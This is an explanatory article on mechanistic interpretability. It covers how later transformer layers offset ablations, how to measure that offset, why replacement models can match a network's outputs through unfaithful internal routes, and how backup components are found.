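# Compensatory errors across layers: when an interpretability result matches a network's output but not its internal route

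## How a network can reach the same output by a different internal route

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called weights, but no description of what they do. Researchers therefore propose descriptions and test them, usually by changing something inside the network and watching the output. For example, they might delete a part they think is idle, or replace a layer with the simple function they think it computes. If they are right, the output should not change.

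Both inferences have a gap. The output may stay the same because the account is right or because other layers make up the difference, and a researcher cannot tell which from the output alone. How other layers could do this depends on how the layers of a language model pass information to each other.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or, in large models, tens of thousands of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

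Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens by reading the stream at one token's position and writing to the stream at another's. An MLP layer processes the vector at each position separately, passing it through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network rescales the total (normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This produces the logits, one score for each possible next token. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

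Because the layers only add, the logit of the right answer is a sum with one term for each component if the rescaling is held fixed. But every layer also reads a total that includes all the earlier writes, so changing one write changes the input to every later layer. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads remove what earlier layers wrote by reading it and adding its negative.

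### What a deletion measures

Ablation means removing a component's contribution during a run. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average output, and resample ablation with the output it had on some other input.

There are two quantities that one might want from such an experiment, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both in the language of causal inference. For the total effect, the researcher changes the component and lets everything after it recompute. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the component but resets every other component to the value it had in the untouched run, so that only the component's own write to the output counts. Taking both as losses in the right answer's logit,

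compensation = direct effect − total effect.

Compensation is also called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a small example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An attention head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has made up for about 0.3.

Suppose a network has two layers that each add to the score of the right answer. Layer 1 adds a = 4. Layer 2 reads a and adds 5 − 0.5a = 3, so the score is 7. If layer 1 is deleted, layer 2 receives 0 instead of 4 and adds 5, so the score is 5. Layer 1 has a direct effect of 4 but a total effect of only 2, because layer 2 compensates for half of the loss.

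Layer 2 follows the same rule before and after the deletion, so nothing in it switched on. In the intact network, the term −0.5a was already lowering the score by 2, and the deletion removed that reduction. A later component that works like this is a counterweight. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is a standing coefficient of this kind, and that each ablation is a dose whose size depends on the data. For example, if layer 1's average write is 3 and the researcher uses mean ablation, layer 1 writes 1 less than before, layer 2 writes 3.5, and the score falls from 7 to 6.5. The drop is only 0.5, but layer 2 has again compensated for half of the change in layer 1's write.

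However, a quite different mechanism can produce the same reading. McGrath and colleagues consider an output y = x + f(x, u), where u is the input and x normally equals u, and ask which functions f would leave y unchanged when x is deleted. One is f = −x, which they call erasure. It makes the output 0 with or without x. Another function returns 0 when x equals u and returns u otherwise, so it replaces x only when x fails. The total effect of x is zero in both cases, but only the second function gives the network anything like a backup.

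Ablation correctly gives layer 1 a total effect of 2 in the two-layer example. Layer 1 raises the score by 4 through its own write and lowers it by 2 through layer 2, so removing the layer would lower the score by 2, not 4. It would be a mistake to take a small total effect as evidence that a component writes little, or that the network doesn't use it.

The subtraction gives only a net figure, since some later components may offset the loss while others that depended on the deleted part do worse. Rushing and Nanda call the second outcome downstream breakage. If deleting layer 1 had lowered the score by 5 points, compensation would come out at −1. McGrath and colleagues expected breakage to be the rule, but in the 7-billion-parameter model they studied, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. They trace this to two downstream responses: a later attention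 layer increases its own contribution, which they named the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score lower it less. A component at an earlier token's position has no direct effect on the prediction, because it can influence the prediction only through attention heads. The formula is therefore of little use for measuring repair after such a component is deleted.

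### What a replacement measures

Other tests replace parts of a network instead of deleting them. Layers are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations, so researchers train more readable substitutes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers it produces for a given input) as a combination of a few learned features. A transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A per-layer transcoder predicts only that layer's output, while a cross-layer transcoder also helps predict the outputs of all later MLP layers. A model in which such substitutes replace several layers is called a replacement model.

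*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two ways of grading a substitute for a layer. Reconstruction is how closely the substitute approximates the layer's true output. Replacement is how closely the whole model's predictions follow the original's, and the paper shows that the two can diverge. Matching the final output is the usual test of an explanation because researchers can collect a network's outputs but have no list of its true steps to compare against, and because the same score applies to any method. The test also seems strict. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call it a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere along the way can badly degrade the result. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after they excluded tokens that the original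 predicted with high confidence.

A bad match with the network's output counts heavily against an explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a good match as necessary but not sufficient for a correct account of the network's mechanisms. The argument that matching the output is a severe test assumes that errors accumulate across layers, and it fails if they cancel.

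Take a chain of two layers, leaving out the running total for simplicity. The first computes h = 2x and the second computes 3h, so an input of x = 1 gives 6. A replacement model computes h = x and then 6h. It also gives 6. Mixing original and replaced layers has a different result:

| Layers replaced | Output of first layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |
| First only | 1 | 3 |
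| Second only | 2 | 12 |

The first substitute produces half of what it should, and the second compensates by multiplying by twice as much as it should. These are compensatory errors. Because 2 × 3 = 1 × 6, the outputs match for every x, and enlarging the test set would not expose the fault. Anyone who studied the replacement model would wrongly conclude that the first layer passes its input along unchanged and the second multiplies by six. This example is invented, but Bushnaq and colleagues found what they call a "compensatory strategy" in real transcoders that they had trained together to reproduce a model's final output.

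### Mechanistic faithfulness

The replacement in the table lacks mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the steps the network performs and not just its outputs. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms turn the same list into the same result. Olah adds that if two sorting programs had to hold the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. This is a reason to train each transcoder to match the true output of its own layer. In the example above, that requirement would have ruled out h = x.

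An explanation can match a network's output but be unfaithful to its internal route, even without compensatory errors. Olah's toy network returns the absolute value of each number in its input, using two units per number. One passes positive values, and the other passes negative values with the sign flipped. A transcoder trained on this network finds the same two units by default. Olah then repeated one input so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder, which was also trained to use few features at a time, learned an additional feature that fires on that input and produces the memorized answer. The output is correct, but the original network has no such feature. The network has only one layer, so no other layer could be compensating for an error.

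Researchers have turned the definition into different measurements. Ameisen and colleagues make the same perturbation in the original network and in a local replacement model, then compare the effects. They build the replacement model for a single prompt by freezing the attention patterns and normalization and adding a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder missed. On that prompt, its outputs equal the original's exactly. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the match includes computation that the corrections perform and the features do not. One layer after a perturbation, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the discrepancies compounded over the layers that followed.

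Bushnaq and colleagues, who split the weights themselves into components, set a stricter standard. On a given input, only some components should matter, so every subset that includes them should reproduce the output, whichever of the others are present. Nobody can test all those combinations. The perturbation measure is practical, but it covers only the changes that someone thought to try. Calling an explanation faithful is therefore not very informative unless the paper also names the test.

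### Three reasons why an output survives

Discussions of compensation often run together situations that have little in common beyond the unchanged output.

When an ablation study deletes a component, the network's own later layers respond to the deletion. This response most threatens claims that a component does not matter because removing it changed little, and rankings of components by ablation. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a model deliberately given a second learned route alongside an internal channel, the workspace. The workspace was set to zero on half of the training examples so that either route could sustain performance. It still contributed to the computation, even though it was replaceable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes more generally that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available. A large total effect is more reliable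 evidence, because it shows that the output depended on the component under that ablation.

When replacement layers are trained jointly and the training objective rewards only the final output, each layer can learn to correct errors made by earlier ones. These corrections come from the replacement training, and the original network may contain nothing that corresponds to them. A researcher who traces a circuit in the replacement model could therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses the same circuit.

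The effects of a set of ablations can also cancel by chance, with no response and no training involved. Suppose one component adds 3 to the answer's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, while removing either one shifts it by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that both components matter on that input, although they would appear irrelevant in a test that only removes them together. This weakens the inference that a small circuit is the whole mechanism when the output survives the removal of everything else. A search for the smallest circuit that preserves the output is especially vulnerable to this error, because it can delete such a pair without changing the output.

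### The order of checks

The best first step in judging a claim about a network's internals is to compare direct with total effects in the network itself. Where later layers offset much of an ablation, further ablations can reveal which components matter only once another is gone. If the claim rests on a replacement model, the next step is to replace layers singly and in different combinations, as in the table. A model that passes may still skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps with the same behavior. The remaining checks are whether the training method allowed one layer to correct another's errors, and then whether the proposed circuit holds up when an adversary picks the ablations. All these checks should come before any claim about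 where a network stores a fact, including claims based on causal tracing (a method for locating factual knowledge inside a model), and before any conclusion about what a matching output establishes.

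## Measuring how far later layers offset an ablation, and why

To measure compensation, a researcher runs the network twice on the same prompt, once intact and once with the component ablated, and compares what every later layer wrote in the two runs. Several groups have done this and all found some form of compensation, but they disagree about its cause, which affects what an ablation score means. One explanation is that the ablation triggers the compensation. The other is that later layers were already counteracting the component, and the ablation removed what they were counteracting.

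### The procedure

The measurement has four steps.

1. Choose a component, a set of prompts and a token whose logit to follow. McGrath and colleagues followed the token that the intact model ranked first, while Rushing and Nanda followed the token that came next in the text. Both subtracted the average logit from every logit, because adding the same number to all of them changes no prediction.
2. Run the intact network and record what each component writes at the final position. Divide each write by the final normalization factor and multiply it by the unembedding. This gives the component's direct effect on the chosen logit.
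3. Run the network again with some other value in place of the component's output. The drop in the logit is the total effect.
4. Repeat the calculation in step 2 on the second run, still using the normalization factor from the intact run. The change in each later component's direct effect is its share of the compensation. Whatever these shares leave unexplained comes from the normalization.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.4. The compensation is then 0.6. If later heads together add 0.1 more than they did before the ablation and later MLP layers add 0.3 more, the normalization accounts for the remaining 0.2.

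A replacement value taken from another input may raise or lower the logit, so the direct effect in this sum should be calculated from the change in the component's output, not from its whole output. Stating the offset as a percentage of the direct effect can also be misleading, because most heads matter on only a few tokens and dividing by a direct effect near zero gives enormous figures. Rushing and Nanda reported many of their results only for the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect was largest.

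These steps measure only changes that affect one logit. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used a broader measure in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and computed how much each later layer's whole output changed relative to its usual size. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the later layers' outputs little, although second-half layers mattered as much to the prediction as earlier ones. Later layers could still be compensating in the second half, because a small change in a layer's whole output can change one logit a lot. The measure also has no sign, so it cannot distinguish compensation from breakage.

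### What to put in the component's place

Step 3 needs a replacement value, but no value in a transformer means "absent". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that even zero is an arbitrary value to the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If a head outputs 10 on average and 11 on the current prompt, zero ablation changes the output by 11 and mean ablation changes it by 1.

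McGrath and colleagues think resample ablation is probably the most principled choice, because every replacement value occurs naturally. The results vary with the input that supplied the value, so they averaged the results over replacements from 15 other prompts. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and then runs the network once, on a value that perhaps no input produces. Less common options include adding noise to the input and searching for the constant that does the least damage.

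The choice of ablation method can create compensation by itself. The final normalization divides the residual stream by its overall size, so an ablation that shrinks the stream amplifies everything left in it. Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in Pythia-160M, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the normalization comes after a last-layer head. For one such head, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalization amplified the remaining logits on 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting it. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization factor fixed. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, however, all three methods changed the normalization by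 similar amounts.

In some experiments, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The average degradation was 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, and each figure varied by about 6 between samples of the data.

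The choice of replacement method matters much more when researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else. When *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ablated the components of interest, results differed by at most seven percentage points across zero, mean and resample ablation. When it kept only those components, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resample ablation. According to the paper, many components outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing them removes that effect. The target logit can even end up higher than in the intact model. Keeping only a circuit and zeroing the rest is therefore a weak test of that circuit.

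### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues were the first to measure compensation systematically, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They took 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, with each prompt ending just before the fact. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball". On every prompt, they ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn and recorded how the direct effect of each later layer changed.

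Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation accounted for 92% of the variance, which means the compensation was highly predictable from the direct effect. The slope was below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablations there still did some damage on average. The relationship was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the last layers had few layers after them to respond.

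The two responses that make up this figure occurred at different depths. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Attention supplied much of the response when early layers were ablated, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from late MLP layers suppressing the top token less.

Those MLP layers fit the definition of a counterweight because they already opposed the attention layers in the intact network. Attention layer 20 is harder to classify. It contributed more after the ablation, but so would a layer with no switch that adds 5 − 0.5a to the score, as in the earlier two-layer example.

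Researchers who had earlier found backup heads in GPT-2 Small suggested that dropout might explain them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would favor networks with spare components. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablations, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. No one ablates a model in ordinary use, so protection against ablation looks like wasted capacity. McGrath and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would make spares useful.

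### Single heads on ordinary text

Because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change and factual recall is a narrow task, Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Compensation appeared in many later layers across these models, so it does not require ablating a whole layer or testing factual recall.

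Compensation was far less regular than it appeared in the layer averages. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the direct effect on another, in which case ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

Part of the compensation came from the final normalization. Let S be the normalization factor in the intact run and S′ the factor after the ablation. If nothing else responds, the answer's logit changes by

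(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 1 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −1.02, so the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1. A 2% change in scale offsets 18% of the head's direct effect because it acts on the entire logit, not just the head's part. The change in scale usually offsets some of the loss because a head that strongly supports the answer tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller.

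Rushing and Nanda put the average contribution of normalization at around 30% of a head's direct effect, but they treat this number as only a rough indication. They computed it on the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Without such limits, the averages were too extreme to interpret.

Another part of the compensation came from individual neurons in later MLP layers, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure neurons. Like the MLP layers in the Chinchilla model, these neurons opposed the answer less once the head was ablated. A few of them accounted for much of their combined effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most to the ablation of one late head offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the responding neurons varied with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no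 single neuron was among the ten strongest responders to the ablation of a given head on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation. They also warned that some of it may be an uninteresting result of putting the network into states that no input would produce. They were less pessimistic about practical work, because a few components matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating a component's importance will rarely hide an important one. The risk of missing a component is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks where compensation may be complete.

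They speculated that the iterative inference hypothesis could explain the offset. On this hypothesis, each layer reduces whatever error remains in the stream's current estimate of the answer. If an early head does a job, later heads capable of the same job have nothing left to correct. If the early head is missing, one of them does the job instead, without any special response to damage. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if its job were already done. But heads that perform basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to be compensated for, which is evidence against the explanation.

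### Layers that correct the layer before them

If later layers oppose earlier ones all the time, the opposition should be visible without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for it in seven families of open models and found it in five: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add for the same token, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and sometimes reached −0.4, far from what chance would give for vectors with thousands of entries. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

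The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network. Csordás and colleagues had likewise found that much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tends to erase what is in the residual stream, while the second half strengthens it. Training creates the pattern, which in OLMo 7B was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had begun to appear at 21%, and kept growing.

Negative similarity could arise if both layers were responding to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues tested this by changing how much of one layer's write reached the next. The next layer opposed the write more strongly when they doubled it and less strongly when they reduced it, and the relationship was nearly linear. The doubling result is especially useful for the dispute about causes because doubling a write removes nothing, so a mechanism that responds only to damage would not be triggered.

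When Patrawala and colleagues removed the write entirely, the next layer began to write in the same direction as the missing layer. This could be a replacement switching on, but a fixed rule can also produce it. For example, if the next layer adds 1 − 0.5a, where a is the earlier layer's write, it writes −1 when a is 4 and +1 when a is 0. They leave open whether this reversal belongs to the same mechanism, and note that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

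The correction is also selective. They calculated how the next layer would respond to small changes along different directions in the stream. Among the directions that the previous layer had written to most strongly, the next layer cancelled many almost one for one and reinforced others by about half. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has gathered more context, removes the wrong ones, but they have not tested this.

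Adjacent-layer correction cannot fully explain compensation. It is absent in GPT-2 and Phi, yet Rushing and Nanda measured compensation in GPT-2, and the backup heads were also found in GPT-2.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* replied to the conclusion that compensation is noisy. It argues that earlier studies could not have found a simple rule, because deleting a component gives only one point on a curve. One point cannot show whether a later component switched on or responded in proportion all along, so the paper varies how much of a component's signal it removes.

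In the main experiments, four instruction-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) classify statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, account for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, then m is the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to any value v gives a dose of

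λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 is the intact model. At 0, the neuron carries no information about which statement it is reading, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, and the average over the dataset is 4. The usual ablations then give these doses:

| Value put in place | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
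|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from a true statement (6) | +1 | −1 |
| Resampled from a false statement (2) | −1 | +1 |

In this invented case, zero ablation doubles the signal on both statements instead of removing it, and on the true statement it also reverses the signal. Mean ablation is neutral here only because this pair's midpoint happens to equal the dataset average. For a pair with activations of 6 and 5, the same mean ablation would give the first statement a dose of −3. In the paper's data, mean ablation reached doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements is about equally likely to change nothing or to swap the signal completely.

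The paper then measures what a later unit contributes at each dose. Its units are directions, fixed vectors that a component adds to the stream in varying amounts, such as the output of a single neuron. The researcher first sets the core to dose λ on a statement and records the margin, meaning how far the right verdict's logit exceeds the wrong one's. The researcher then runs the partner statement, with the core set equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and records the later unit's activation. The third run repeats the first, with the core still at dose λ, but gives the later unit its activation from the partner run. The drop in the margin from the first run to the third is the unit's contribution, E(λ). The core is at the same dose in both runs, so the damage done by changing it cancels out.

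The proposed law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a "relay" in the paper's terms, because it passes the core's signal on. For one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted own term is −0.195 and γ is −0.653. On the fitted line, its contribution is about −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 when the core is neutral and +0.46 when the core's signal is reversed.

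Throughout, the neuron opposes whatever the core writes, so it helps the right verdict once the core is writing the wrong one. Someone who looked only at the two ends would see the neuron switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might mistake it for a backup.

Of the 81 later directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted those at +½ and −½ with a held-out R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The typical response did not stay flat and then rise, as would be expected of a component that responds only to serious damage.

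This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because the test doses lie between the fitted ones and a curve with a quadratic term predicted the responses better than the line did. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

Other results make it unlikely that the slopes are an artifact of the intervention. The same units responded in the same way in the base models, before instruction tuning. The weights also partly predicted the slopes, which tended to be larger in units whose input weights aligned more closely with the direction the core writes in (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, this alignment does not distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

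### How much the dose results settle

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the response, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures describe different interventions. The 4.5% is a bound for three example neurons, one in each of three models, when the core takes on its partner's value or overshoots it. Such a swap need not shrink the stream. The paper accepts that deletion does shrink it and that normalization is a real source of compensation there, so anyone running an ordinary ablation should still hold the normalization fixed. The small figure does show that rescaling cannot explain the counterweights in the experiment, and multiplying a contribution by a positive number can never change it from opposing to supporting.

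The main results also come from one task, measured at one token. The paper selected its 81 directions from units whose output weights visibly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units.

A second test used components that other researchers had chosen. GPT-2 Small has a well-studied circuit for completing a sentence with the correct one of two names, and the paper varied the dose on two heads that supply the name. Seven of the ten later heads that these two can influence followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including some of the circuit's known backup heads. The largest slope, seven times the next largest, belonged to a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever token the model is already predicting. Another head's response was curved, but it became straight when the experimenters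 also held the copy-suppression head fixed, because the signal had been reaching it largely through that head.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. Copy suppression fell almost to zero, as expected if the retrieval heads had been triggering it, while backup heads contributed more. A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still responded, but the backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. The backup heads were therefore not simply reading the retrieval heads' output directly and opposing it. They may respond through intermediate components, as the GPT-2 head did, or to the damage itself, but the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

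*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also does not claim to rule out damage-triggered backups in general. It says that finding a component anywhere that has no coupling to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would refute its account. Its explanation of the earlier noise is plausible, since uncontrolled doses would make the results vary from prompt to prompt, but the paper does not reanalyze Rushing and Nanda's data to check.

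### Recruited by damage or present all along

The two accounts can agree on every number that an ordinary ablation produces. In the two-layer example, layer 1 adds a = 4 and layer 2 adds 5 − 0.5a. Now suppose instead that layer 2 always adds 3, unless a falls below 1, in which case it adds 5. Deleting layer 1 gives a direct effect of 4 and a total effect of 2 in both networks. Weakening layer 1 by half separates them:

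| Layer 1 writes | Score with a counterweight | Score with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (intact) | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

With the counterweight, the total effect of 2 is the layer's net contribution to the intact score. The direct effect of 4 overstates the layer's importance, and an explanation that leaves out the counterweight will predict too high a score. With the backup, nothing offsets the layer's 4 points in the intact run. The total effect then understates the layer's contribution, because 2 of the points that remain after the deletion come from a response that doesn't occur in the intact run.

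The accounts also differ on what a small ablation score implies about redundancy. If the score is small because of a backup, the network has another way to do the layer's job. With a counterweight, there may be no other way, since the score may be small only because the layer's write and the opposition to it nearly cancel. Under either account, the total effect is enough for someone who only wants to know what deleting the layer will do, perhaps to remove an unwanted ability.

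Several kinds of experiment now directly support standing opposition, in which later layers counteract an earlier layer's write even in an intact network. In one experiment, researchers strengthened a layer's write without damaging anything. Standing opposition probably explains much of what earlier studies called self-repair. The evidence for backups that activate only after damage is weaker, but the experiments so far would have missed many of them. Small changes to an intact network can reveal standing opposition but not these backups, which stay inactive until another component is removed.

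## Finding components that matter only after another is removed

Ablating components one at a time misses any component that another can replace. Suppose a network outputs max(a, b), the larger of two components' values, and a = b = 1. Removing a component sets its value to 0. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested each component separately would conclude that neither matters, although the whole output depends on them.

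### When either part is enough and when both are necessary

A network like this contains an OR gate, because either component is enough. If it output min(a, b), the smaller value, it would need both components and contain an AND gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that the two gates require opposite experiments.

Both experiments use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior being studied, and a corrupted prompt that changes some key detail. Noising runs the clean prompt but gives a component its activation from the corrupted prompt. If the behavior breaks, it depended on that component. Denoising runs the corrupted prompt but gives a component its activation from the clean prompt. If the behavior returns, restoring that component was sufficient to bring it back. The table gives the outputs when a and b are 1 on the clean prompt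 and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Rule | Clean run | Noise a | Noise a and b | Corrupted run | Denoise a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noising one component at a time therefore reveals both inputs of the AND gate and neither input of the OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. Both methods reveal the inputs of a plain sum. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a sum an ADDER gate and proposes running both searches and comparing the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and connections that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. The two searches must be equally strict, or some inputs of a sum will pass only one of them and get the wrong label.

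Most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on noising. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that prune connections one by one keep only part of an OR gate. In the example, removing input a does no harm, but input b then becomes essential, so the method keeps it. Methods that estimate every effect from gradients keep neither input.

Denoising can find a parallel component that was active in the clean run, but it has almost nothing to restore for a backup that wrote almost nothing in that run. Backups also tend to make up for only part of a loss, so Heimersheim and Nanda expect that ablating the main component will usually still cause a visible drop. This drop helps researchers find the main component but not its backup.

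### The name movers of GPT-2 Small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known backup components while studying how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior, known as indirect object identification, to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

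They measured performance by the logit difference, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. To check for spare copies of the name movers, they ablated all three at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

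They then repeated their search for heads that write directly to the output, this time in the ablated network, and called the eight most influential ones backup name mover heads. In the intact network, four of these behaved much like name movers and two copied both names equally. The other two copied the subject, which is the wrong answer, so their role after the ablation would have been hard to predict from their ordinary behavior.

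A test of output alone would not have exposed the missing backups. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, which was 0.46 away. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If F measures performance, M is the model, C is the circuit and K is any set of heads in the circuit, then

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

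should be small for every K. Suppose an explanation of max(a, b) includes only a. With K = {a}, the explanation outputs 0 and the network still outputs 1, so the test exposes the gap. The smaller circuit failed in this way when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role. The 26-head circuit passed both versions.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this kind of search into a general procedure. The researcher starts with a known primary set of components, such as the three name movers, and looks for the components that take over when that set is removed.

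1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining component on its own, measure how much the logits change, and restore it.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the logits again. This run is the new baseline.
4. With the primary set still missing, ablate each remaining component in turn and measure the change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract each component's effect in step 2 from its effect in step 4, and rank the components by this growth.

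The size of an effect is Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts. Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability the intact model assigns to that token, and v̄ is the average of the vᵢ, weighted by pᵢ. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the result, and the calculation does not require a label for the right answer.

In the max(a, b) example, removing a makes b's effect grow from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0. Removing the whole primary set at once also matters. If the output is max(s, t, u) and all three values are 1, u has no effect until both s and t are removed, so a search through pairs would miss it.

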